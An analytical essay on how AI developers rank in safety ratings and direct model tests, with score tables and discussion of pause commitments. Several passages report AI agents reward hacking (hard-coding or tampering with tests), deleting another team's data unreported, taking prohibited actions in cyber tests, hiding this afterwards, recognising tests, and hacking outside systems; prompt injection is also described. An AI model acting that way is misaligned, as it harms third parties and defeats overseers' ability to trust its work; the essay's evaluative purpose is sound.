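Researchers at UC Berkeley assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in April 2026 against high-priority practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), they found that the companies followed the practices to varying degrees and called for better documentation and controls. The article gives no scores or ranking, so it doesn't show which company did best.

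Anthropic leads the safety ratings but not the Stanford-led transparency index of 2025, while xAI does poorly in both. Exame reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle of the index, far behind IBM, which scored 95 out of 100, and that xAI was joint last with 14. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) places Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba in the bottom half. The index measures general openness, including on subjects such as training data and computing power, which have less to do with catastrophic risk.

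Tests of the models themselves show a less stable order, and the leader depends on the test. iAfrica reports results from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up that runs a tracker of 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to get a high score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, two of Anthropic's Claude models in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two other Google models did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers compromised them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, with Anthropic's models close behind. Google's position therefore depends on which of its models Gray Swan tested.

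## Whether the gaps last from edition to edition

A gap between two companies means less if it disappears six months later. The order of the companies, their scores, and the distances between those scores can all change from one edition of a rating to the next, but they don't always change together. If every score rose by half a point, the order and the distances would stay the same. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI could halve without changing their order.

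The AI Safety Index has the longest series of comparable scores, with four editions that use one grade scale and broadly the same six domains. SaferAI changed its method after its first round, and Stein-Perlman rebuilt AI Lab Watch's scorecard a year after launch, so their comparable series are shorter.

### Four editions of the index

The scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* and the next three editions, Summer 2025, Winter 2025 and Summer 2026.

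| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | Not rated | 0.98 | 0.87 |
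| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | 0.33 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Anthropic came first in every edition, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind always took the next two places. Google DeepMind was 0.23 ahead of OpenAI in the first edition, but OpenAI has led it by 0.23 to 0.34 since. The order below them is much less stable. Zhipu has held fourth place, xAI held it twice before dropping to seventh, and Meta went from last of six companies to fourth of nine.

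Anthropic's score has changed by no more than 0.03 since July 2025. Meta's has doubled over the series. xAI's score was about half a point above its starting level during 2025, but ended 0.10 below it.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrank from 0.81 to 0.54 and then to 0.36, and was 0.38 in July 2026. Its lead over Meta stayed between 1.34 and 1.58, even though both companies' scores rose by more than half a point. Its lead over xAI was about 1.4 or 1.5 in the first three editions and then grew to 2.01.

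The wide gap between the top three developers and the rest is recent. In December 2024, third-placed OpenAI was only 0.21 ahead of fourth-placed Zhipu. The gap between third and fourth place grew to 0.53 in July 2025 and 0.91 in December 2025, then narrowed to 0.69 as Meta improved.

### What moved between December 2025 and July 2026

The top three companies' scores barely changed between the last two editions. Anthropic fell by 0.01, OpenAI by 0.03 and Google DeepMind by 0.07. Meta rose by 0.22, while Z.ai fell by 0.24, xAI by 0.52 and DeepSeek by 0.55.

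The domain scores show where these changes came from. FLI published them to two decimals in December 2025 but only as letters in July 2026. It appears to round down, since Anthropic's 2.65 for its safety framework in December became a C+ rather than a B-. If FLI used the same rule in July, each letter stands for a known range, and a reader can calculate the smallest possible change in each score.

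Anthropic's overall score stayed steady, but its scores in individual areas changed more, and in opposite directions. Its risk assessment score fell by at least 0.48, from 3.18 to the C+ range, while its current harms score rose by at least 0.27 and its governance score by at least 0.18. OpenAI also lost at least 0.3 in risk assessment and gained at least 0.3 in existential safety. The leading companies' overall scores are therefore more stable than their scores in individual areas, partly because changes happened to cancel out.

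Meta's largest gain was in information sharing, where its score rose from 0.85 to at least 1.3. In December the reviewers had marked it down because its leaders publicly dismissed existential risk and it lobbied hard against regulation. By July they had noticed a change of attitude after a leadership reshuffle. Meta also answered FLI's survey, ran more evaluations and published a more detailed framework with provisions on loss of control. Its score for current harms fell by at least 0.33, and the reviewers cited its record on children's safety.

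xAI lost the most in information sharing, where it fell from 2.20 to below 1.3, and in governance, where it fell from 1.20 to below 0.7. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI did not submit the survey for the first time since the index began. In December the survey had been its main source on xAI's unpublished whistleblowing policy. xAI had described who was responsible for it, how it kept investigations independent and how it protected staff from retaliation. Without new answers, the reviewers had much less to credit. They also criticised the company's silence on most policy questions.

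The reports about sexual images that Grok generated explain little of xAI's fall. The company scored 0.57 for current harms in December, so even a zero in that domain would have cut its overall score by less than 0.10, out of a total fall of 0.52. The reports may have influenced grades in other domains, but FLI does not say so.

Z.ai's overall score fell even though its score for current harms rose by at least 0.7. In December the reviewers praised the company for letting outside evaluators publish their results without censorship and for having them test models before wide internal use. Z.ai commissioned no outside tests of its newer model before release, and its risk assessment score fell from 1.50 to below 0.7. Its scores also fell in governance and information sharing, where FLI found no clear governance structure or channel for whistleblowers.

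DeepSeek's fall is the hardest to explain. Its scores for information sharing and current harms each dropped by at least two-thirds of a point. The reviewers mention poor benchmark results and a lack of material to assess, and FLI records US allegations that DeepSeek supports the Chinese military. But the company had no published safety framework or whistleblowing policy in December 2025 either. Its July 2026 score is close to its score of a year earlier, which suggests the December score was the unusual one.

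### How much the index itself changed

Part of any movement between editions may come from changes in how FLI measures companies. The biggest revision came between the first two editions, when FLI cut the indicators from 42 to 33 and the survey from 85 questions to 34. It stopped assessing carbon offsets, the collection of training data from websites and companies' terms of service. Between the same editions, Zhipu fell from fourth place to sixth and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind.

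OpenAI's rise of 0.78 in that period is the largest in the series. The Future of Life Institute credited the company with publishing its whistleblowing policy, outlining a stronger approach to risk in its framework and testing models before adding safeguards. At least 0.33 of the rise came from information sharing, where OpenAI went from a D- to a B. It had declined to take part in the first survey but answered the second. The institute had also moved its lobbying indicator from information sharing to governance, which probably helped OpenAI because the reviewers criticised it for opposing safety laws.

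FLI moved lobbying back to the information sharing domain in December 2025. Google DeepMind, another company that reviewers criticised for lobbying, then dropped by 0.72 in information sharing and rose by 0.80 in governance. The move explains only part of these changes, because Google DeepMind had also told FLI about its whistleblowing policy for the first time. Moving a topic between domains affects the overall score much less than the domain scores, because the domains count equally. Readers who follow one domain over time could easily mistake the effect of such a move for a change in a company's behaviour.

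The first edition also explicitly penalized companies that did not engage with the survey by lowering their transparency score one grade step. This took about 0.05 off their overall score, too little to have changed the order of any two companies.

The December 2025 edition replaced two one-off tests of models' resistance to attack and added benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety and three indicators on voluntary commitments. It also gave the reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. FLI had admitted in the previous edition that its method was "rather Western-centric" because it rewarded self-governance and information sharing, which it considered less prominent in Chinese corporate culture.

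Z.ai and DeepSeek then had that edition's two largest rises, 0.50 and 0.65. Reviewers praised the labelling of AI-made content and the reporting of incidents that Chinese law requires. DeepSeek's score rose from 0 to 1.74 for information sharing and from 0 to 1.00 for risk assessment, even though FLI assessed the same R1 model both times. DeepSeek may have published more about R1 in the meantime, but FLI was still asking it for system cards and basic evaluations. The new guide probably accounts for much of the rise. It doesn't explain why the scores fell again in July 2026, because FLI kept the guide.

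In July 2026 FLI kept all 35 indicators and added two under current harms. One of these, on military use, partly revives a first-edition indicator on military applications. Even with the additions, Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all scored higher in current harms than before. If a reviewer weighted indicators evenly, the two new ones would make up about 4% of the overall score. They may have lowered Meta's score, since one of them records incidents like Meta's jury verdict over children's safety.

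The panel changed less than the indicators did. Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur have graded every edition. Yoshua Bengio served only on the first panel. Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined in December 2025. By July 2026 two reviewers had left and Robert Trager had joined, so six of the seven reviewers had also graded the previous edition.

Replacing one reviewer would lower a company's overall score by 0.2 if five reviewers graded it in every domain and the newcomer marked it a full letter lower than their predecessor had. That drop is several times larger than any of the top three's recent changes and about as large as Meta's rise or Z.ai's fall, but well short of the falls at xAI and DeepSeek.

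When the same reviewers grade successive editions, a change in a company's score is more likely to reflect new evidence. However, reviewers who remember their last grades may start from them, and those who preferred one company in 2024 may prefer it in 2026 for the same reasons. FLI could show how much changes in the panel affect the results by publishing the scores from the returning reviewers alone.

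The panel's overall strictness may also vary between editions. Scores rose for five of six companies in July 2025 and six of seven in December 2025, but fell for seven of eight in July 2026. That drop could reflect a harsher panel or companies weakening their pause commitments. Gaps between companies are safer to compare across editions than scores, because a general change in strictness affects both companies' scores.

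### SaferAI's three rounds

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, used a 0-to-5 scale and were based on all of the companies' public documents. Anthropic scored 2.2 and xAI scored 0. In July 2025 SaferAI scored only safety frameworks and gave percentages: 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI.

Converting the old scale to the new one is misleading. Anthropic's 2.2 out of 5 becomes 44%, which makes its score appear to fall nine points in nine months, but SaferAI had stopped counting much of what Anthropic published. xAI's score rose from 0 to 18% because it published a framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI had none at the end of 2024 and had published a draft by the middle of 2025.

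SaferAI rated Google DeepMind above Meta in October 2024 and below it in July 2025. In the first round, Google DeepMind had a framework and Meta had only promised one, but Meta published its own before the second round. SaferAI also stopped giving credit for research papers and test reports, where Google DeepMind was much stronger. This left only the frameworks to compare, and Google DeepMind's was more loosely worded. Google DeepMind could therefore have fallen behind Meta without becoming less careful.

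The five companies were in the same order in SaferAI's December 2025 scores, and no company's score had changed by more than two points. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Meta's lead over Google DeepMind each shrank from two points to one. Small gaps therefore lasted in SaferAI's ratings, though similar ones in the index often did not. This is roughly what one would expect when a small team applies one method to the same kind of document twice within a few months. The team is consistent, but another team might still put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta.

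The two raters reacted differently to Google DeepMind's revised framework. In July 2025 FLI's panel gave Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI the same 1.5 for safety frameworks, and SaferAI also had them nearly tied. Google DeepMind then extended its framework to cover manipulation and misalignment. By December the panel had raised Google DeepMind's score to 2.45 and Meta's only to 1.62, while SaferAI's total for Google DeepMind stayed at 20%. SaferAI scores 65 criteria, so covering more kinds of risk probably adds little to the total if the wording stays vague.

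### How big a gap has to be

The first three editions of the index contain 64 pairs of companies that FLI rated again in the next edition, counted separately for each edition. The companies' order reversed in nine of these pairs.

| Gap between two companies | Pairs | Reversed by the next edition |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.25 | 15 | 6 |
| 0.25 to 0.49 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.50 to 0.99 | 18 | 0 |
| 1.00 or more | 24 | 0 |

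Every lead of at least half a point, or about one and a half grade steps, has so far lasted to the next edition. Smaller leads reversed in 9 of 22 cases, close to the half expected by chance. The largest lead to reverse was Zhipu's 0.46 points over Meta in December 2024.

Over a longer period, a lead of half a point can reverse. xAI's lead over Z.ai fell from 0.61 in July 2025 to 0.05 in December, and by the following July xAI trailed by 0.23. A full point is a safer threshold, since no lead that large has come close to reversing. The largest swing against a leading company between any two editions was 0.97, when Z.ai (then called Zhipu) went from 0.36 ahead of xAI to 0.61 behind.

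By this rule, Anthropic's leads over Meta, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek are likely to last, as are Google DeepMind's over Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek. Google DeepMind's lead of 0.69 over Meta will probably last through the next edition, but perhaps not the one after. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI and OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind are too small for the rule to cover.

A lead's record in past editions, as well as its size, is evidence of whether it will last. Anthropic has been ahead of OpenAI in all four editions, which is some reason to expect it to stay there. Meta's lead of 0.67 over xAI passes the half-point test, but xAI was ahead in the previous two editions, and completing the survey could restore some of the points xAI lost.

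The rule is weak because its threshold comes from the same data it describes, so the data were bound to fit it. The pairs are also far from independent, since a single fall in xAI's score affects its gap with every other company. If the 42 pairs with gaps of at least half a point were separate trials, seeing no reversals would be consistent, at the 95% level, with a true reversal rate of up to 7%. But the pairs come from only three changes of edition. If each change counts as one trial, the same calculation allows for the rule to fail in up to 63% of future changes.

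The index's record also covers only 19 months, and four of the graders were the same in every edition. The half-point rule would fail if Meta overtook Google DeepMind in the next edition, or if xAI moved back ahead of Meta.

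## Whether the scores reflect conduct or disclosure

A large and lasting gap between two companies' scores could still reflect a difference in how much they publish. Suppose two developers have identical internal practices, including their pre-release tests, their protection of model weights and the kind of officer who can stop a launch, but one publishes twice as much about these practices. All three ratings would put the more open company ahead, though for somewhat different reasons.

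### How the ratings would separate two identical companies

The effect of disclosure is easiest to calculate with SaferAI's method. Suppose two companies are equally careful, but one describes all its safety practices and the other describes only half of them, equally well. If the first scores 34%, as Anthropic did in December 2025, the second would score about 17%, because it would get 0% for every criterion it left out. That gap is almost as large as the one between Anthropic and xAI, which scored 16%.

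On AI Lab Watch, a company that started from Anthropic's 27% and lost half its points would have about 14%, between OpenAI's 17% and Meta's 5%. But part of that loss would be fair, because Stein-Perlman gave credit for publishing safety research and sharing information about risks, and these two categories supplied 12.3 of Anthropic's 27.5 points. A company that keeps its research to itself has done less of what those categories measure, so the two companies' practices would not be identical.

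AI Safety Index scores are harder to predict because the reviewers use no formula. If a company that disclosed little lost one full letter only in information sharing, its overall score would drop by 0.17. If thin evidence lowered its grade by a letter in every domain, the drop would be 1.0, more than Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind. xAI's governance score fell sharply after the company stopped answering the survey, which suggests that disclosing less lowers scores well beyond the information sharing domain.

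### How much of Anthropic's lead depends on publication

The six domains of the index depend on disclosure to different degrees. The Future of Life Institute says the current harms domain covers demonstrated outcomes, and outsiders supply much of the evidence for it, including benchmark results and press reports of incidents. For safety frameworks and information sharing, reviewers grade what companies publish, sign and say in public. The other three domains concern what companies do, but reviewers learn about this mostly from model cards, policies and survey answers. The table divides Anthropic's lead among these groups, using the letter grades from Summer 2026.

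| Rival | Safety frameworks and information sharing | Current harms | Risk assessment, existential safety and governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 37% | 26% | 37% |
| Google DeepMind | 36% | 19% | 44% |
| Meta | 33% | 22% | 44% |
| xAI | 32% | 21% | 47% |

Roughly a third of Anthropic's lead over each rival comes from the two domains that assess publication. Only a fifth to a quarter comes from the domain that depends least on what companies report about themselves. Anthropic is ahead in that domain too, so it would still lead without any credit for openness, but there would be much less evidence for its lead.

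The institute says that having to trust official company reports is a significant limitation given the stakes. One of its key findings is that public reassurances from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their commercial conduct and positions on legislation, which made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". If that is right, scores in the safety frameworks domain warrant the most caution, because that domain grades little except stated commitments.

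Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI also acknowledge that taking frameworks at face value could underrate a company with strong practices but sparse documents, or overrate one that promises a great deal but does not follow through. They say outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits. They also worry that ratings may encourage companies to make impressive commitments for the sake of their reputation.

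A company can also score well for weak commitments. It can define a capability threshold but set it so high that a dangerous model can be released without reaching it. It can promise outside audits but choose auditors who lack expertise or independence. SaferAI's method cannot detect either problem, and the researchers say that doing so would require internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work.

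### Why openness may deserve credit anyway

One defence of the ratings is that disclosure is itself a safety practice, because it lets outsiders check what companies do. Stelling and colleagues chose criteria that cover what they believe companies should document publicly. For example, both versions of Anthropic's pause commitment are public, so readers can see that the company weakened it. DeepSeek has published no framework, so readers cannot make the same comparison.

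On this view the thought experiment is slightly misleading. The quiet company may be as careful today as the one that publishes, but outsiders could not tell if it became careless next year, and its staff would have no public promise to hold it to. Companies that publish also risk more, since California can fine large developers that break their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues regard that exposure as part of the purpose of frameworks.

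The defence works better for some disclosures than for others, because some claims are easier to check, even though publishing either kind looks equally open. An outside laboratory with access to a company's model can run its own trial to test the claim that the model gives novices little help with biological weapons. But if a company says its safety officer can stop a release, outsiders may have to wait for a dispute to find out whether that is true.

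Silence can also be evidence about conduct. A developer with strong practices has good reason to advertise them, so a developer that says nothing is more likely to have weak ones. How much more likely depends on how often developers with strong practices keep quiet. Suppose half of all developers have a strong internal review process, 80% of those publish the fact, and none of the others claim to have one. Then 17% of the silent developers have a strong process. If only 30% of the developers with a strong process publish the fact, the figure rises to 41%, and silence is much weaker evidence of poor practices.

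Careful companies may keep quiet to avoid legal liability or to avoid helping attackers. Missing documents are also probably weaker evidence against Z.ai and DeepSeek, which work in a system built around government standards, than against xAI, whose American rivals publish a good deal.

This reasoning also assumes that careless companies don't claim to be careful. In the example with 80% publishing, if half of the careless companies claimed a strong process, only 62% of the developers making that claim would have one. The value of a published commitment as evidence depends on how often companies keep such commitments.

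### Promises and reports that fell short

xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card is the clearest case of a company doing less than it had written. The dates make it look worse. xAI released the model in July 2025, with cyber results above the thresholds in its draft framework, and published a final framework without those thresholds in August.

A draft does not commit a company to its thresholds, and the company may have good reason to drop one, for instance because it relied on a test that proved too easy. But Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders struggle to tell a sensible correction from a weakening of standards when companies revise frameworks without a change log or an explanation. Here the company removed the thresholds after its own model had passed them, which makes it harder to accept without evidence that the change was a sensible correction.

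The episode had little effect on the ratings. SaferAI does not score model cards, so the missing card did not lower xAI's score there. On AI Lab Watch, xAI's score for risk assessment rose afterwards, probably helped by the final framework, even though that framework dropped the thresholds.

A company can also publish every report it promised without showing whether its models are safe to release. On 9 June 2025 Stein-Perlman published a post titled "AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims". To judge whether a test result shows that a model is safe to release, a reader needs to know what result would have worried the company, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and why the actual result falls short of the worrying one. A company that reports a biology benchmark score and then asserts that the model is below its threshold has not explained how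 the score supports that claim.

Stein-Perlman's own scorecard shows how hard it is to act on this criticism. Although he doubted the reports, he gave much more credit for risk assessment to companies that tested their models and described the tests than to those that offered little to examine. This seems reasonable, since even a flawed report shows that somebody ran a test. But the score then measures effort and openness more than the model's safety.

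Even if Anthropic followed its published rules, a rater could not learn from them how the military used its model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of the model and forfeited the contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. That refusal is better evidence of conduct than a policy document, because the company gave up business. Yet when interviewers pressed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the model's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how it had been used. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

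### Testing the models directly

Researchers can test companies' models instead of relying on the companies' accounts, so a company cannot improve its result by writing a longer policy. Gray Swan, for example, writes its own benchmarks, runs new models on them and keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that hard-code the answers to the automated tests checking their work, or tamper with the tests, sometimes after being told not to. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) gives an example from Gray Swan's benchmark in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB item another team was still using and didn't report it.

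The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's average rate of cheating across the scenarios. Multiplying that rate by 25 converts it to a number of scenarios. A model that cheated every time in that many scenarios and never in the others would have the same average. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from TechCrunch's reporting, as relayed by iAfrica, and the rest come from Gray Swan's page.

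| Model | Developer | Reward hacking | Equivalent number of scenarios out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | 4.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | 15.7 |

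The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is less than one scenario, so a slightly different set of tests could remove it, but Grok 4.7 would still be far behind both. On this benchmark, the companies at the top and bottom of the five-company ranking are roughly where the raters put them, while Google DeepMind's models are spread across most of the range.

Another test of cheating ranked OpenAI and Anthropic in the reverse of Gray Swan's order. Britain's AI Security Institute counted how often models took out-of-scope or prohibited actions to succeed in its cybersecurity evaluations. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model the institute tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Both rankings can be right, because the institute tested older models on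 different tasks. The models also often failed to admit to cheating when questioned afterwards.

Cheating rates depend on the test as well as the model. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, which suggests that their training prevents cheating only when they can find an honest solution. Simple changes that made the test environment harder to exploit cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, without reducing the models' success. A low rate may therefore mean that a model is well behaved, that the tasks were easy or that the environment offered few shortcuts.

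Tests of prompt injection produce a different order. In this attack, which the US standards agency NIST also calls agent hijacking, instructions can be hidden in an email, website or code repository that an agent processes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best in Gray Swan's test. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time.

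Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it tests. Its news page lists Anthropic and OpenAI as users of its security platform, and their models took the top seven places for reward hacking. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. The results give this claim some support, since Nvidia helped develop 12 of the benchmarks, yet its model came last on prompt injection.

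The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, combines six benchmarks into a Risk Index from 0 to 100, on which lower is safer. The benchmarks measure whether a model answers dangerous biology questions, resists jailbreaks, is overconfident, gives false answers under pressure, and behaves deceptively or harmfully in text-based games. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest frontier model in late 2025, with a score of 33.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came ninth, although it led on nearly all general capability benchmarks.

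That result fits Anthropic's first place in the ratings, but it is not fully independent evidence, because the index's reviewers see the Center's benchmarks as one indicator of current harms. The average also gives overconfidence on academic questions the same weight as willingness to help with virology. A reader who cares mainly about catastrophes might prefer the individual results.

### From a model's behaviour to a company's practice

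A model's behavior is distinct from how its developer manages risk. Two Google DeepMind models, produced under the same safety framework, had reward hacking results of 8.0% and 62.8%, a wider gap than the one between Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7. Google DeepMind's practices may have improved between its two models, or it may have put more work into the newer line, but the framework alone cannot explain the difference.

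Benchmarks cover models that companies chose to release, under conditions that testers chose. A careful company can build a badly behaved model, discover the problem and decide not to release it. The model would then not appear on outside trackers, and the company would get no credit for its most careful decision. A careless company can release a model that does little harm only because it isn't very capable.

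Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's own audit of Claude Opus 4.5, summarised by the Center for AI Safety, found that the model was measurably safer than earlier ones but tended towards dishonesty and recognising when it was being tested. Good benchmark results are a less reliable guide to how such a model behaves in ordinary use.

Still, a company chooses to release a model, so a bad result is a fair reason to ask about that decision. If a model cheats in most runs of an outside test, its developer either missed this or knew and released the model anyway. The developer may have had a good justification, such as limits on using the model as an unsupervised agent. Gray Swan's figures don't show which explanation is right. A detailed model card could, so outside tests are most useful when there is a company document to compare them with.

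### Protecting the weights

Protecting model weights from theft is the most important practice that the index leaves out. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring and would not be bound by any pause commitment. The Future of Life Institute instead looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, but a developer may test thoroughly whether its model can break into other people's computers and still protect its own computers poorly.

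The other two ratings do not show how well a company would withstand an attack today either. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and malicious insiders. Level 4 is meant to withstand ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 their top-priority operations.

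If the report is accurate, the two companies at the top of the Summer 2026 index probably could not stop a determined government from taking their best models. The report also rates the two about equally on security, where careful practice matters a great deal. Google DeepMind ranks below both in the index but may have better security, as Stein-Perlman believed in 2024. The comparison matters less for Z.ai and DeepSeek, since anyone can download the models whose weights they release.

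An outsider would need access inside a company to settle such questions. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to discuss such access, and Zvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company. Their value to raters will depend on what they are allowed to examine and whether they can publish their findings without the company's approval.

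### Incidents after the evidence closed

Incidents in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered outside systems became public after the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so they did not affect the Summer 2026 grades. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties during British safety tests, and that an OpenAI case was very similar to one Anthropic had disclosed. OpenAI said its evaluations had used reduced safeguards and did not reflect ordinary use. Moody (2026) describes an earlier case in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and, on 26 May, began posing as its administrator. OpenAI apparently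 knew about this for months before it became public in September, so a rater who checked the company's incident reports that summer would have missed it. These cases are a poor basis for reordering the companies, because developers with more capable models and more demanding tests are more likely to have such incidents, and those that investigate and report them provide the evidence that would count against them.

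## What it means for one company to be more careful

When people call one AI developer more careful than another, they may mean that it has better documents, tests and governance, that it is careful enough for the danger its models pose, or that it would hold back even if it lost money or its place in the market. A company can fit one of these descriptions and not the others. For example, a hospital with the best hygiene record in its region may still infect too many patients, and its managers may still refuse to close a ward in a busy winter.

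Raters examine little beyond documents, tests and governance, so their ratings are most informative about those areas. Anthropic's large leads over Meta and xAI are evidence of a real difference there, although raters mostly see what companies choose to show them. Mistral disputes the standard, telling Axios that the AI Safety Index penalises open models, whose users can build in their own safety controls, and that it is also risky to let a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone.

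### Careful enough for the risk

Whether a company is careful enough doesn't depend on its rivals, so its grades matter more than its rank. In the July 2026 index, no company received more than a C+ overall, and none received more than a D+ for existential safety.

Some reviewers objected to the companies' whole approach as well as to how little they had done. One argued that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention" and because it leaves out the setting in which people use the model. Another made a similar complaint about alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, and said that some of the worst harms so far, such as cyberattacks and users' suicides, happened because models were too eager to please or obey. If these reviewers are right, the leading companies could do much more of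 the same research and still deserve a D.

How much care is enough also depends on how large the risk is, and FLI's panel is more worried than many people. A reader who thinks an AI catastrophe very unlikely could be satisfied with a C+. But the panel's low opinion has some support from inside Anthropic, the top-rated company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework, explained it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He did not think the catastrophic risk from the AI systems of the time was high, but he wrote that neither the old policy nor the new one could keep risks low on a voluntary basis, and that it was true that "we can't leave this up to the companies". Anthropic says in the new policy that it cannot, acting alone, guarantee the safety of AI able to automate the work of top research teams.

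### How the pause commitments weakened

A rating is a poor guide to whether a company would hold back when doing so would put it at a disadvantage. A pause commitment doesn't constrain a company until a model triggers it, and until then raters can only grade its wording. SaferAI gave four quite different promises the same score, and none of the index's indicators deals specifically with pausing.

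The best-known commitment was Anthropic's, which it had described as a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The promise always had an exception, which GovAI traces through the policy's versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any rival about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said that in that case it would press the US government to regulate.

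Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the general promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, mainly for models it calls "highly capable", which could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

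| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant |
| Every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
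| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the case that worries Anthropic most and the one in which a pause would be most expensive. In April 2026 the company added that it might consider pausing in other cases too. In the July version, it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic regards the addition, which leaves the decision entirely to the company, as mostly a clarification.

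According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers also found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had backslid on its own commitments. They criticised OpenAI for leaving room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates only partly support this. Google DeepMind and Meta revised their frameworks in April 2026, after Anthropic, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) came out ten months before Anthropic's change.

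The panel wants companies to treat the promise to pause as a red line that applies whatever their competitors do. Like SaferAI's researchers, it objects to promises that depend on competitors, which it thinks encourage a race to the bottom. FLI is also unimpressed by the companies' recent statements in favour of a pause. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have endorsed the option of pausing, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that each can verify. FLI points out that nobody has defined what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

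### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's main reason for avoiding unilateral commitments is the collective action problem. It warns in its policy that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

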